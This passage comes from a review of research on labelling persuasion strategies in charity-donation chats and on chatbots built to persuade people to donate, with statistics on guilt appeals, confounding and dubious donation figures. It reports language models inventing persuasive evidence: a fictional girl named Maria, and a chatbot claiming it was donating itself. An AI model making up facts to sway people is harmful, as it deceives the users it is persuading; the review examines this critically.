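The scheme is less detailed in practice than it looks. The main model never used five of the 41 strategies and used another 14 fewer than 20 times each, so only 22 were used at least 20 times. Some of the divisions are also odd. Rational appeal (928 turns) and logical appeal (45 turns) are separate strategies, and liking is in the same category as calls to action. Questions about whether the persuadee knows the charity or has donated before fall under conversation management, although Wang and colleagues count both kinds of question as strategies.

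Petrova and colleagues used three open models that run on local computers: Qwen3 from Alibaba, Mistral-Small-3.2 from Mistral AI and Phi-4 from Microsoft. They chose models from different developers so that their findings would not depend on the quirks of one developer's models. Each model received the same prompt, which contained the turn, up to five earlier turns, and the full list of strategies with definitions. Each model had to choose a category first and then a strategy within it, so choosing the wrong category ruled out the correct strategy.

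The models' labels often differed. Kappa was 0.38–0.54 for strategies and only slightly higher, 0.44–0.62, for the 11 categories. All three models assigned the same category to 47.5% of turns and the same strategy to 34.1%. Disagreement was particularly large for guilt induction, the strategy behind the study's main finding about donations. Qwen3 labeled it in 104 chats, Phi-4 in 36 and Mistral in 35, but only 16 chats received the label from all three.

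Petrova and colleagues also compared the models' labels with Wang and colleagues' human ones. The two schemes are too different to match strategy by strategy, so Petrova's team reduced both to three broad classes: persuasive appeal, persuasive inquiry and non-strategy. On the 3,047 persuader turns in the 300 labelled chats, kappa was 0.507 and macro-F1 was 0.703. This macro-F1 is higher than the 2019 network's, but choosing among three classes is much easier than choosing among 11. The comparison also does not test whether the models can distinguish guilt from empathy, because both count as appeals.

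Only one check covered the detailed labels. An expert in persuasive dialogue reviewed 100 turns, chosen to cover all the strategies, and accepted the model's label for 84 of them. Most of the other 16 involved similar strategies, such as emotional appeal and empathy appeal.

An expert's approval of the model's label is weaker evidence than blind labelling, where the expert chooses a label without seeing the model's answer. A reviewer who sees "guilt induction" next to "Don't you want to help stop that?" will probably accept it, but might have written "emotional appeal" on a blank form. Approval only shows that a label is defensible, and several labels may be defensible for the same turn.

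The disagreement between the models suggests that this matters. Suppose every turn had exactly one correct strategy and each model found it 84% of the time. All three would then agree on at least 52% of turns, even if their mistakes never overlapped, but they agreed on only 34.1%. Either the other two models were much less accurate, or the expert accepted many labels that had equally good alternatives. The sample was also small, with only two or three turns per strategy, and only one expert checked it. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that the expert verified the labels rather than labelling the turns independently, and they leave a blind test with several annotators to future work.

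Other studies that use language models as labellers have similar limits. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), ChatGPT-4o labelled sentences from donation chats and two other scenarios, and one author judged 88% of 210 labels correct. About half the donation sentences were greetings, chit-chat and the like, which are easy to label, so accuracy on the strategies alone may well be lower. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) asks a model to name the three main strategies in a transcript from Chen and Yang's eight, so a persuader who relies on one strategy will still get three labels.

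A better approach to overlapping strategies is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) does this for the classical modes of persuasion, such as appeals to reason and appeals to emotion, using GPT-5.1 as the labeller. A reply with statistics and a moving story can then count as both. But the task gets harder as the list of strategies grows. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) tested language models on six broad strategies, both with a separate question for each and with all six at once. Without training on the task, the models performed only moderately well in every language.

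*MADS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Baidu, is the closest thing to a recent test on the original ten labels. The researchers gave a language model refined descriptions of the ten strategies and counted an answer as correct if at least two of three attempts succeeded. They report that its accuracy "nearly surpasses" that of the original classifier, but give no figures. None of these studies reports a score for a frontier model on the full ten-label task. Petrova and colleagues' models are small, so stronger ones might agree better with human coders. But when two labels are reasonable, even a much stronger model has to guess which one the coder chose, so its score may stay well below 100%.

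### Labelling without a fixed list

These classifiers can find only the strategies on their lists, and chatbots may persuade in ways the lists leave out. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had a language model propose the strategies instead. Their data were 4,790 conversations in which chatbots tried to change people's views on the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants.

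The researchers first gave GPT-5 mini ten conversations from each of two groups, such as two different chatbots, and told it how persuasive each group had been. The model suggested three causes for the difference. After repeating this with several batches, the researchers asked it which causes kept coming up, then merged similar ones into a list of ten strategies. Finally, GPT-5.2 rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each strategy. A research assistant also assessed 100 of the conversations, and the agreement is shown below. Weighted kappa is like ordinary kappa but penalizes small disagreements, such as 4 against 5, less than large ones.

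| Strategy | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Suggesting actions outside the chat | 0.94 |
| Naming sources, evidence and numbers | 0.90 |
| Offering specific alternatives or compromises | 0.76 |
| Challenging the user's position | 0.72 |
| Responding to the user's own claims | 0.70 |
| Building rapport and affirming concerns | 0.66 |
| Appealing to morals and values | 0.58 |
| Asking about the user's situation | 0.50 |
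| Framing the talk as joint problem-solving | 0.49 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty and trade-offs | 0.22 |

Agreement was highest for strategies that are easy to spot in the text, such as citing a named study or suggesting a call to a representative. It was lower for tone and lowest for hedging. On hedging, the assistant looked mostly for expressions of uncertainty, while the model gave more weight to trade-offs, which explains the low agreement. Chen, Kalla and Le consider both readings of the instructions reasonable. If they are right, the rating scale combines two things, and a finding about "hedging" could concern either.

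The method found strategies that fit none of the ten charity labels, such as offering a compromise policy. But GPT-5 mini was told which group had been more persuasive, so it was explaining a known result and could easily have produced plausible but wrong explanations. Comparing groups also tends to miss any strategy that all the chatbots use equally. And the list depends on the conversations being compared, so applying the method to donation chats would probably produce a different one, which makes it hard to compare findings across studies.

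### Recurring confusions

Different classifiers make many of the same mistakes. The 2019 network had most trouble with personal stories, which it sometimes labelled as emotion appeals because they contained emotional words. RoBERTa-based models tended to label them as non-strategy instead. "I like to give a little money to charity each month" is a personal story in Wang and colleagues' scheme, but it could easily be read as small talk. There were only 91 personal stories, about 18 in each round of testing, so a few mistakes could noticeably change the macro-F1.

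The 2019 network also confused foot-in-the-door with logical appeal. Logical appeals were hard to separate from emotion and credibility appeals too. Chen, Ghosal and colleagues give the example "Save the Children is able to give away nearly everything they gather," which implies both that a donation will do some good and that the charity is trustworthy.

Sometimes the human label is doubtful. One persuader wrote that they were supposed to ask about people being killed in Syria, but added, "I don't want to cause you any emotional discomfort". The human coder labelled this an emotion appeal, and one of the models classified it as a logical appeal. The persuader seems to be declining to make an emotion appeal, though mentioning the killings may have had the same effect. A classifier's answer counts as correct here only if it matches the coder's label.

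A high score would therefore show that a program can reproduce one team's labels on similar chats, but the score might not carry over to other settings. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, scarcity appeared in only two donation sentences but made up 15% of the sentences in a hotel scenario. A classifier trained on charity chats would have had almost no examples of scarcity to learn from.

A high score also would not show that the strategies work, because a clumsy emotion appeal and a moving one get the same label. Labelling errors can also distort any link between strategies and donations. Suppose people donate 10 percentage points more often after a certain strategy, but half the chats that a classifier marks as containing the strategy don't contain it. The measured difference will then be only about 5 points.

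Errors of this kind hide real effects, but other errors could create false ones. Petrova and colleagues gave their models up to five earlier turns along with the one to be labelled, and these could include the persuadee's replies. If a model is more likely to label a line as guilt induction when the persuadee has just sounded reluctant, guilt induction will appear to be associated with refusals even if the line had no effect.

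## Which strategies go with donations in recorded conversations

Once chats have strategy labels, researchers can compare donation rates in chats with and without each strategy. Wang and colleagues did this with the PersuasionForGood chats that people had labelled, and Petrova and colleagues did it with all 1,017, using labels from language models. Because the persuaders chose their own strategies, these comparisons can show that a strategy and a donation tend to occur together, but not that one caused the other.

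### The 2019 regression

Some people had taken part more than once, so Wang and colleagues kept only each person's first chat, which left 252 persuadees. They recorded whether each persuadee donated, ignoring the amount, and used logistic regression to estimate how each factor is related to the odds of a donation. The odds are the number of donors per non-donor (60 donors and 40 non-donors make odds of 1.5), and a coefficient of b multiplies them by e^b.

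Only donation information, the explanation of how the payment works, was statistically significant. Its coefficient of 0.31 corresponds to multiplying the odds of a donation by 1.36. Most of the other coefficients were close to zero, including those for logical appeal (0.06), emotion appeal (0.03) and self-modelling (−0.02). Credibility appeal, the most common strategy, had a slightly negative coefficient of −0.11. Personal story had the largest coefficient, 0.36, but it was not significant, probably because persuaders told so few stories.

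Even the result for donation information is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues tested ten strategies without correcting for the number of tests. If no strategy were related to donations and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one "significant" result.

The direction of the link between instructions and donations is also unclear. Wang and colleagues suggest that instructions make giving easier, but add that people who already want to give may ask how to do it. One chat reprinted in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) fits the second explanation. The persuader explains that the money comes out of the task payment only after the persuadee asks, "How can i donate? in what way?"

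Goodall and colleagues found a similar link when they reanalysed the 300 labelled chats. Each extra use of donation information was associated with about 1.28 times the odds of a donation (p = 0.013), after adjusting for age and four psychological measures. Because the chats are the same, this is mostly a check on the calculation. Petrova and colleagues' larger study also can't confirm or rule out the link, because none of its 41 strategies corresponds to donation information. Their models probably labelled payment details as "logistics", a conversation-management label that the team did not test.

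### Personality

Wang and colleagues also compared donations with questionnaire answers, this time in the whole collection. More agreeable persuadees donated more often, as did those who put more moral weight on caring for others. Both results have p < 0.001, low enough to remain significant after correcting for the 37 coefficients the team reports. Older people, rational decision-makers and people who value benevolence also donated more often, but only at p < 0.05, a level that about two of the 37 coefficients would reach by chance.

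The team also tested whether the link between each strategy and donations varied with personality. Emotion appeals were linked to more donations among extroverts. Questions about the persuadee's own experience were linked to more donations among neurotic people and fewer among people who put more moral weight on authority. Foot-in-the-door was linked to more donations among intuitive decision-makers.

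These results would be useful to a chatbot designer if they held up, but they come from testing at least 120 combinations of strategy and trait on the 252 persuadees. About six combinations would pass the significance test by chance alone. Some of the results are also hard to explain. Among agreeable people, for example, asking whether the persuadee knew the charity went with fewer donations, and the coefficient was large (−1.34). Wang and colleagues warn against reading much into the interactions until someone has labelled the remaining chats. Petrova and colleagues have since labelled them, but left personality out of their models.

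### Guilt and reciprocity in all 1,017 chats

Petrova and colleagues first tested whether any of their 11 broad categories of strategy, such as emotional influence or authority, was related to donations. None was significant after the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Commitment and consistency came closest, with a corrected p-value of 0.146.

They then put the nine most common categories into one regression and measured its fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

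pseudo-R² = 1 − ln L(categories) / ln L(baseline)

Here L is the probability that a model gives to the full set of outcomes, and the baseline model uses only the overall donation rate of 53.6%. The result was about 0.015, with similar values for all three labelling models. In other words, adding the categories raises the typical probability given to what each persuadee did from the baseline's 50.1% to about 50.7%.

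The strategy categories predicted donations poorly, but this doesn't show that the strategies are useless. The average chat contained between four and five strategies, and appeals to norms, morality or values appeared in 72% of chats. Recording only whether each category appeared therefore does little to distinguish the chats, and it doesn't measure how well the persuader used each strategy.

The team also tested the 22 individual strategies that appeared in at least 20 chats. Three stood out:

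| Strategy | Donated when present | Donated when absent | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt induction | 32.7% | 56.0% | below 0.001 |
| Reciprocity | 72.2% | 52.2% | 0.034 |
| Commitment and consistency | 63.5% | 51.2% | 0.049 |

Guilt induction was the only strategy that went significantly with fewer donations. Wang and colleagues could not have found this, because their emotion label combines guilt with empathy and anger. The counts behind the percentages are 34 donors in 104 chats with guilt and 511 donors in 913 chats without it. The odds ratio is therefore:

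(34 / 70) / (511 / 402) = 0.486 / 1.271 = 0.38

Petrova and colleagues also fitted a model that adjusted for reciprocity and for the persuadee's average mood and interest during the chat. The odds ratio for guilt rose from 0.38 to 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.95). If the donation rate started at 56%, a ratio of 0.38 would lower it to 33%, and a ratio of 0.60 would lower it to about 43%. So roughly half of the apparent effect disappears once the model adjusts for how the persuadee was responding.

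The remaining half is hard to interpret. The mood and interest scores cover the whole chat, including replies after the guilt appeal. If guilt puts people in a bad mood and the bad mood stops them giving, adjusting for mood hides part of a real effect. But a rough average of mood may also miss much of the reluctance that was there before the appeal, in which case the adjustment removes too little. Petrova and colleagues call this model exploratory and chose its variables because they had shown the strongest links in the earlier tests.

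Labels from all three language models give almost the same gap for guilt, between 23.0 and 23.9 percentage points. This agreement is limited evidence for the gap, because the models flagged only 16 chats in common. Six of those 16 persuadees donated, and with so few chats the underlying rate could be from about 15% to 65%. The three analyses also share the same persuadees and donations, so if reluctant persuadees provoke guilt appeals, the gap will appear whichever model labels the chats.

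The reciprocity result depends more on the labeller. The difference was 20.1 points with Qwen3's labels, 10.4 with Phi-4's and a non-significant 5.8 with Mistral's. The result for commitment and consistency is borderline. Petrova and colleagues describe it as non-significant after the Bonferroni correction, although the corrected p they print is just under 0.05.

### Persuaders react to persuadees

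A gap like the one for guilt can arise even if guilt has no effect. In an invented group of 1,000 persuadees, half are willing, and 80% of these donate. The other half are reluctant, and 30% of these donate. Persuaders try guilt on 10 of the willing people and 90 of the reluctant ones, and it changes nobody's mind. Of the 100 people who hear a guilt appeal, 8 + 27 = 35 donate (35%). Of the other 900, 392 + 123 = 515 donate (57%). The gap is 22 points, close to the real one.

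The persuadee's willingness to donate is a confounder in this example because it affects both the persuader's choice of strategy and the donation. If the persuadee has already decided and the persuader responds to that decision, the problem is reverse causation. Both problems are likely in these chats because persuaders could see every reply before choosing their next move.

The timing of guilt appeals suggests that some persuaders turned to guilt after a refusal. Petrova and colleagues divided the 104 chats with guilt appeals by when the first one came. The donation rate was 45.9% when it came early, 34.3% when it came in the middle and 15.6% when it came late. Only the late group differed significantly from chats without guilt appeals, where the rate was 56.0%. A persuader who first uses guilt late in a chat has probably already heard a refusal, which is less likely early on. The early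 group's donation rate was still about ten points lower than the rate in chats without guilt appeals, but the group contained only 37 chats, so chance could explain the difference.

Replies to guilt appeals were also less positive than average. On a scale from −1 to +1, they averaged +0.02, against +0.37 for replies to all strategies, and 27% of them were negative. That fits psychologists' findings on reactance. But a persuadee who was already annoyed would also reply less positively, and Petrova and colleagues don't compare persuadees' moods just before and after the appeal. That comparison would be a better test, and their released labels should make it possible.

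The order of events probably makes reciprocity look more effective than it is. Petrova and colleagues' example of the strategy is "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself." The persuader is evidently replying to someone who has just offered to give. If many matching offers come after a promise, chats with reciprocity will have a high donation rate even if the offers have no effect. The odds ratio for reciprocity is 2.4 with or without adjustment for mood and interest, but the adjustment doesn't solve this problem because the scores don't record whether the promise or the offer came first.

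Calls to action, or direct requests to donate, went with fewer donations (odds ratio 0.70) in a regression that included all the common categories plus mood and interest. These requests could put people off, but the link may also arise because persuaders have more reason to repeat a request when the first one fails.

Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies*, tried to determine the direction of influence with an algorithm that infers a diagram of causes from statistical patterns. In their diagram, the persuadee's behavior often leads to the persuader's next strategy. For instance, a negative reaction to donating leads to a logical appeal, and a negative answer to a question leads to an emotion appeal.

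This agrees with the idea that persuaders adapt, but the method is not reliable enough to prove it. Zeng and colleagues also report that persuadees' closing remarks prompt credibility appeals, citing 265 chats that contain both. But Wang and colleagues found that credibility appeals came mostly near the start of a chat, so in many of those chats the supposed effect must have come before its cause. These algorithms also generally assume that no unmeasured factor influences both a cause and its effect, but a persuadee's generosity is one such factor.

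Persuadees' own words predict donations better than persuaders' strategies do. Given a random donor and a random non-donor, a model that uses only strategy categories ranks the donor higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Petrova and colleagues' model with mood, interest, guilt and reciprocity does so 67% of the time. Dutt and colleagues found that every kind of resistance in their scheme except counter-argument went with refusing to donate. Some of this is circular, since "I'd love to give" counts as interest.

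### Influence on words and influence on giving

Goodall and colleagues measure influence with semantic transfer entropy, which is how much the persuader's earlier messages help a language model predict the persuadee's next message, in bits. It does not depend on strategy labels. If the persuader's messages raise the probability the model gives the persuadee's next word from 1/8 to 1/2, the gain for that word is two bits.

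The amount of influence persuaders had was unrelated to donations in a regression on the 300 labelled chats (coefficient −0.03, p = 0.84). When the team repeated the measurement with two other language models, the correlations between influence and successful persuasion were also small and non-significant.

This makes sense because the measure shows who sets the topic rather than who persuades whom. Asking "Have you donated to charity before?" makes the next reply much easier to predict, since it will probably be about past donations, but the question may not change the persuadee's willingness to give.

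### Promises and payments

Promises made in the chat did not reliably predict what people gave afterwards. Wang and colleagues identified 236 persuadees in the labelled chats who agreed to donate. When they privately typed in an amount, 88 gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had promised and seven gave more.

Wang and colleagues print percentages of 43%, 11% and 3% beside these counts. These fit a total of about 205 rather than 236, since 88 out of 236 is 37%. The team may have left out repeat participants when working out the percentages. With either total, around two in five people who said yes gave nothing. More agreeable people seemed more likely to keep their word, but the result was not statistically significant.

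The gap between promising and donating matters for any study that counts a "yes" as a success. It also suggests a fairer test of matching offers: whether, among people who had already promised to donate, those who then received an offer kept their promise more often. Neither Wang's team nor Petrova's reports this comparison.

### Impossible amounts

The reported donation amounts are less reliable. Participants could give no more than their small task payment, but published averages for the same collection of conversations differ by a factor of more than 100.

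| Average gift | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $0.35 | Wang and colleagues | Not stated; it could include persuaders' gifts or leave out impossible amounts |
| $0.48 | Calculated from Zeng and colleagues' total | 997 persuadees, after removing amounts over $20 |
| $2.17 | Petrova and colleagues | All 1,017 persuadees, including those who gave nothing |
| $39.74 | Goodall and colleagues | The 300 labelled chats, probably using promised amounts |

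A few large entries explain most of the difference between $0.48 and $2.17. An average of $2.17 across 1,017 persuadees means a total of about $2,200. When Zeng and colleagues removed 20 chats with recorded gifts above $20, the remaining gifts came to $477.62, so 2% of the chats account for nearly four-fifths of the recorded money. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, report that the recorded amounts run up to $700. Persuadees with such large entries may have left out a decimal point, typed cents as dollars or not been serious.

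The $39.74 must come from different figures. Multiplied by 300, it comes to almost $12,000, more than five times the total that Petrova and colleagues' average implies for the whole collection. Goodall and colleagues also count 220 donors in the 300 chats, but there can be at most 212, because Wang and colleagues found 88 people in those chats who promised to donate and gave nothing.

A likely explanation is that Goodall and colleagues used the amounts people mentioned in the chat, which Wang's team also recorded. Goodall and colleagues describe 61% of the donations as "unchanged". In Wang and colleagues' counts, 88 + 22 + 7 = 117 people gave a different amount from the one they promised, so 183 of 300, or exactly 61%, did not. If so, Goodall and colleagues' result for donation information concerns promises and may not hold for actual gifts. Their median of $0.25 is believable for either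 promises or gifts.

These errors affect donation amounts much more than whether someone gave at all, so they probably don't distort the guilt and reciprocity percentages, but they could distort findings about amounts. Petrova and colleagues report an average gift of $0.67 in chats with guilt appeals and $2.34 in chats without them. A single $700 entry in the second group would add $0.77 to its average. They confirmed the difference with a test that uses only the rank order of the gifts, but that test may mostly reflect the larger share of people who gave nothing after a guilt appeal.

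The same problem affects their finding that a donor's mood has almost no connection with the size of the gift. The ordinary correlation was 0.03, but a few huge entries can distort it. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to such entries, was 0.11 and statistically significant, so happier donors may have given slightly more.

Labruna and colleagues tried to predict the donation amount from the persuader's side of the chat alone. A language model scored each chat on six strategies, and a small neural network turned the scores into a dollar figure. The network did far better than language models that guessed the amount directly, but its R² was −0.19, meaning its squared errors were 19% larger than if it had guessed the average donation every time. This is a weak test of whether strategies matter, because the six include distraction and attacks on reputation, which suit political arguments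 better than charity appeals, and because no analysis of the persuader's words could predict which persuadees would type an impossible amount.

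## Systems that write a reply for a given strategy

In recorded chats, persuaders choose their strategies as they go, so a strategy's effect is hard to separate from that of the persuadee's mood. A chatbot can avoid this problem, but only if it can write a reply that uses the strategy researchers give it. Chatbot designs differ most clearly in how they handle objections. Suppose Tom, the persuadee from the earlier example, writes, "How do I know my money won't be misused?"

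### Jessie, a chatbot with a fixed agenda

The simplest design stores sentences and picks among them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, used the PersuasionForGood chats to build a chatbot called Jessie, which handled each message in three steps:

1. A classifier assigned the user's message to one of 14 dialogue acts, such as asking about the charity or agreeing to donate. It was right 62% of the time. Hand-written rules and text patterns raised this to 84.1%.
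2. A dialogue manager chose what to do next from a fixed agenda. Jessie greeted the user, asked some questions and then went through the appeals in order: credibility, emotion, logic, self-modelling, foot-in-the-door and personal story. It left this order only to answer a question or when the user agreed to give. In that case it asked for the amount, tried for a larger one and confirmed the figure.
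3. Jessie produced the text. Its questions came from templates, because the team wanted identical wording for an experiment that compared them. For appeals, it looked for sentences that human persuaders had written in reply to a message like the user's, and chose at random from the best three.

Jessie measured similarity by shared words, giving more weight to words that are rare across the collection. "Misused" would therefore count more than "money".

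Shi and colleagues took the order of appeals from Wang and colleagues' work and called it the recommended optimal order. But a later paper from the same group describes it as the most probable strategy at each turn. That makes it a record of what amateur persuaders usually did, and nobody had shown that it raised the most money.

Jessie would probably classify Tom's message as a question about the charity, give a stored answer and add the next appeal on the agenda. If the classifier mislabelled the message, Tom would get the appeal without the answer. One user complained that the chatbot "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". Shi and colleagues think classification errors could explain this.

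Retrieval returns sentences written by people, but a sentence may not suit the conversation or be true when a machine says it. In one published chat, Jessie tells a parent of two that it doesn't know what it would do "if I was raising my kids in Syria", then adds that if anyone could have fun there, it's kids.

The approach is still in use. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes a system that retrieves sentences from the human chats for each chosen strategy. It compares messages by meaning instead of shared words, and it can generate a reply as a fallback.

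### Language models trained on the chats

A language model can write a new sentence for the conversation at hand. It normally predicts each word from the words before it. To make it follow a strategy, researchers add the strategy's name to the input, so that the probability of a reply x with n words becomes:

P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, c)

Here c is the planned strategy. The model trains on many human sentences with their labels and should learn what tends to follow each label.

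With only 300 labelled chats, this worked poorly. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue*, trained BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, in this way. Fewer than 30% of its replies matched the planned strategy or other dialogue act. They then added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = −log P(x | c) + α × [f(y) ≠ c]

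A classifier f labels the model's reply y. The bracket equals 1 if the label differs from the plan and 0 if it matches, and α sets the size of the penalty. With this penalty added, 62.4% of replies matched the plan.

A model can follow its plan and still fail to address what the user says. When one student asked BART who had founded the charity, it replied that the charity was an international NGO. Chen, Shi and colleagues therefore put BART inside a larger system, RAP ("response-agenda pushing"). One part answers factual questions by finding the most similar question in the human chats and reusing its answer. The general-purpose chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 responds to comments. BART then adds the next appeal.

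RAP would give Tom an answer that a human persuader once gave to a similar question, followed by an appeal that takes the answer into account. This improves on BART alone, but the answer is only as good as what an online worker typed around 2018. RAP also struggled with new topics. When a student brought up the war in Ukraine, BlenderBot produced nothing that passed its safety filter, and BART had not been trained on any mention of the country. BART's reply was about conflicts elsewhere and included a statement that it was making a donation itself.

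In *Would You Like to Make a Donation?*, Song and Wang (2024) replaced the fixed agenda with a strategy selector, a program that picks a strategy based on the user's message, the conversation so far and the turn number. The language model GPT-2 then writes the reply, with the strategy's name marked in its input. The selector picked the same strategy as the human persuader 46.4% of the time, though Song and Wang point out that several strategies may suit the same moment, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake.

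The system was worse at writing replies than at choosing strategies, and the choice of strategy hardly matters when the reply is garbled. In the paper's sample chat, a user asks, much as Tom did, how the charity will use the money. The system replies that it will pay for "flights to and warehousing for the kids".

### Prompted large language models

Large language models made most of these techniques unnecessary. In *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) described the strategy in the prompt and asked for a reply. Human evaluators rated the results above those of models trained on the donation chats, and above the original human replies. The human replies were a weak comparison, since amateurs wrote them with a tip sheet. But a researcher can now add a strategy by describing it in a sentence, without collecting any examples.

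*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) gives its persuader model a short prompt containing two basic facts about the charity and the payment, and one-line definitions of strategies such as the logical appeal. The model must choose one strategy per reply, keep the choice private and write fewer than 50 words. It must not invent facts, and if it lacks a detail, it must return to the facts it has. It would probably tell Tom that the research team passes donations to the charity, which is honest but doesn't answer his question about what the charity does with them.

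#### PersuGPT

Models that write well can also produce training data for situations that researchers can't easily stage. In *Persuading across Diverse Domains*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2024) give the example of a father persuading his rebellious daughter to avoid conflicts at school. They had GPT-4 write such conversations and used them to train a model called PersuGPT.

They started with 128 keywords, such as "ecological protection", and had GPT-4 expand them to 580. GPT-4 then turned keywords and pairs of keywords into 13,000 scenarios in about 35 domains, and listed strategies for each one using a guide based partly on Cialdini's principles. Finally, it wrote about 76,000 conversations (78,000 elsewhere in the paper).

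At first, the team had two copies of GPT-4 play the two roles. The copy playing the daughter sometimes replied that it was an AI assistant and did not have conflicts with others. Asking for a third-person story instead mostly fixed this. Annotators judged 96% of the sampled stories natural, compared with 84% of the role-plays. Annotators found only 81 of 100 scenarios reasonable.

In each turn, GPT-4 also wrote a short passage that summarised what the user wanted and chose a strategy. Jin and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model, to write this passage before every reply. They then trained it to prefer replies that did better in simulated conversations, a method that belongs with strategy planning.

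With Tom, PersuGPT might first write that he is worried about trust and that it will stress transparency. It might then assure him that the charity publishes its accounts. Nothing in the design checks whether the charity does so.

Human annotators rated replies from 1 to 5, where 5 meant correct and highly persuasive. The averages suggest what each part of the method contributed:

| Model | Average rating |
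|---|---|
| Llama 2 without extra training | 2.35 |
| Llama 2 trained on the conversations | 4.19 |
| The same, with the reasoning passage | 4.22 |
| PersuGPT, with simulated practice added | 4.35 |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 |
| GPT-4 with the reasoning passage | 4.17 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the conversations themselves. Writing down the user's intention and a strategy added only 0.03 points for Llama 2 and 0.16 for GPT-4, and it lowered ChatGPT's rating from 3.91 to 3.83. These results only weakly support the idea that choosing a strategy explicitly improves replies. A capable model may already use a sensible strategy without stating it.

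The data also contain 229,598 differently named strategies, of which 222,298 appear fewer than ten times. A label such as "highlight Python demand" is a summary of one argument. It is useful for writing a reply that makes that argument, but researchers couldn't use it to test whether a general kind of strategy works.

#### PersuaBot

Language models sometimes make up the evidence for their appeals. When asked to raise money for Save the Children, one model invented a girl named Maria who left school because of poverty and returned with the charity's help. An ordinary fact-checker would delete this story, but it is the most moving part of the reply.

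Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, designed a chatbot called PersuaBot that keeps the strategy and replaces the evidence. It works as follows:

1. A language model drafts a persuasive reply without any list of strategies.
2. The model splits the draft into parts and names the purpose of each in its own words, such as "tell an impact story".
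3. It breaks each part into factual claims, searches the charity's website for evidence and decides whether the evidence supports them.
4. If a claim fails, it searches for something else that would serve the same purpose. A search for Maria is useless, but a search for an inspiring story about a rescued child finds Maha and Maya, two sisters injured by a landmine in Yemen. If the search finds nothing, the model drops that strategy.
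5. A separate module looks up answers to the user's questions. The model then rewrites the whole reply using the facts it has collected.

Of all the designs, PersuaBot gives Tom the most useful answer. When a user asked it almost exactly what Tom asks, it replied that the charity had independently audited accounts and that 85% of its spending in fiscal year 2021 went to programme services. The user asked several more questions and then said they intended to donate, though they were role-playing and gave no money.

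Accurate facts don't always make a sensible reply. When a simulated user said they would rather spend their money on themselves, PersuaBot suggested donating through an individual retirement account, which has tax advantages. PersuaBot also doesn't check statements without factual claims, such as "your gift will change a child's life", although these may do much of the persuading.

In conversations with real users, 94.3% of PersuaBot's claims passed a fact-check, compared with 76.1% for GPT-3.5, the model it was built on. Workers checked a total of 465 claims from four chatbots. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the gain from PersuaBot's own fact-checking might be smaller with a current model.

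#### Thirty-one strategies from several disciplines

PersuaBot lets the model devise its own strategies. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (Nozue, Nakano and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model a list of 31, expanded from Wang and colleagues' ten by drawing on social psychology, behavioural economics and communication theory. The additions include door-in-the-face, scarcity, time pressure and framing (presenting the same choice as a gain or as a loss avoided). The team compiled the list with help from ChatGPT and Claude.

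The prompt gives GPT-4o the conversation and the list. The model analyses the situation, names the most suitable strategy and writes one short sentence. For Tom, it could choose a credibility appeal, or it could choose "social proof" and mention how many others have given. But the prompt contains little about the charity beyond its headquarters and general purpose, so any figures would have to come from the model's training data.

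Two annotators compared 300 pairs of conversations. They preferred the version with 31 strategies in 72.5% of pairs and the version with ten in 18.7%, and rated the rest as ties. Their agreement was only fair (kappa 0.375), and they came from the researchers' university and partner company.

The comparison also changed two things at once, since the longer list defined each strategy and the shorter one only named them. A test in English with simulated donors suggests that the definitions matter a good deal. The donors agreed to give in 181 of 300 chats with 31 defined strategies but in only 153 with the 31 names alone, about the same as the 154 with ten names. Yet adding definitions to the ten strategies reduced the successes to 131, perhaps because the team copied the definitions from Wang and colleagues' paper without adapting them for a chatbot.

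GPT-4o also made little use of the new strategies. In the main experiment, which was in Japanese, about half of the best version's messages were emotion appeals or foot-in-the-door, and only about a tenth used a strategy with no counterpart among the original ten. In one failed chat, the simulated donor says money is tight, and the chatbot asks them to imagine their dollar "bringing a ray of hope" to a child in a war. The donor agrees that this sounds wonderful but repeats that they can't afford it.

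Nozue and colleagues also tested single replies in 1,000 of the scenarios Jin's team created, with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. The 31-strategy version won 35.1% of comparisons with the ten-strategy version and lost 25.7%. In the 327 cases where it used one of the new strategies, it won 35.2% and lost 29.4%. If the new strategies explained its success, its lead should have been larger in those cases, but it was 5.8 percentage points, compared with 9.4 overall.

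### What text measures can show

Many teams score replies automatically because this takes little time or money. One common method measures how much a reply overlaps with what a human persuader wrote at the same point. BLEU-4 counts shared runs of up to four words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

Word overlap is a poor measure of how persuasive a reply is. If the human answered Tom with "Their accounts are public", the reply "The charity publishes audited figures every year" would score close to zero, though it is just as good. Song and Wang's system scored 2.82 on BLEU-4 and GPT-2 without strategy labels scored 2.38, both very low on a scale that normally runs to 100.

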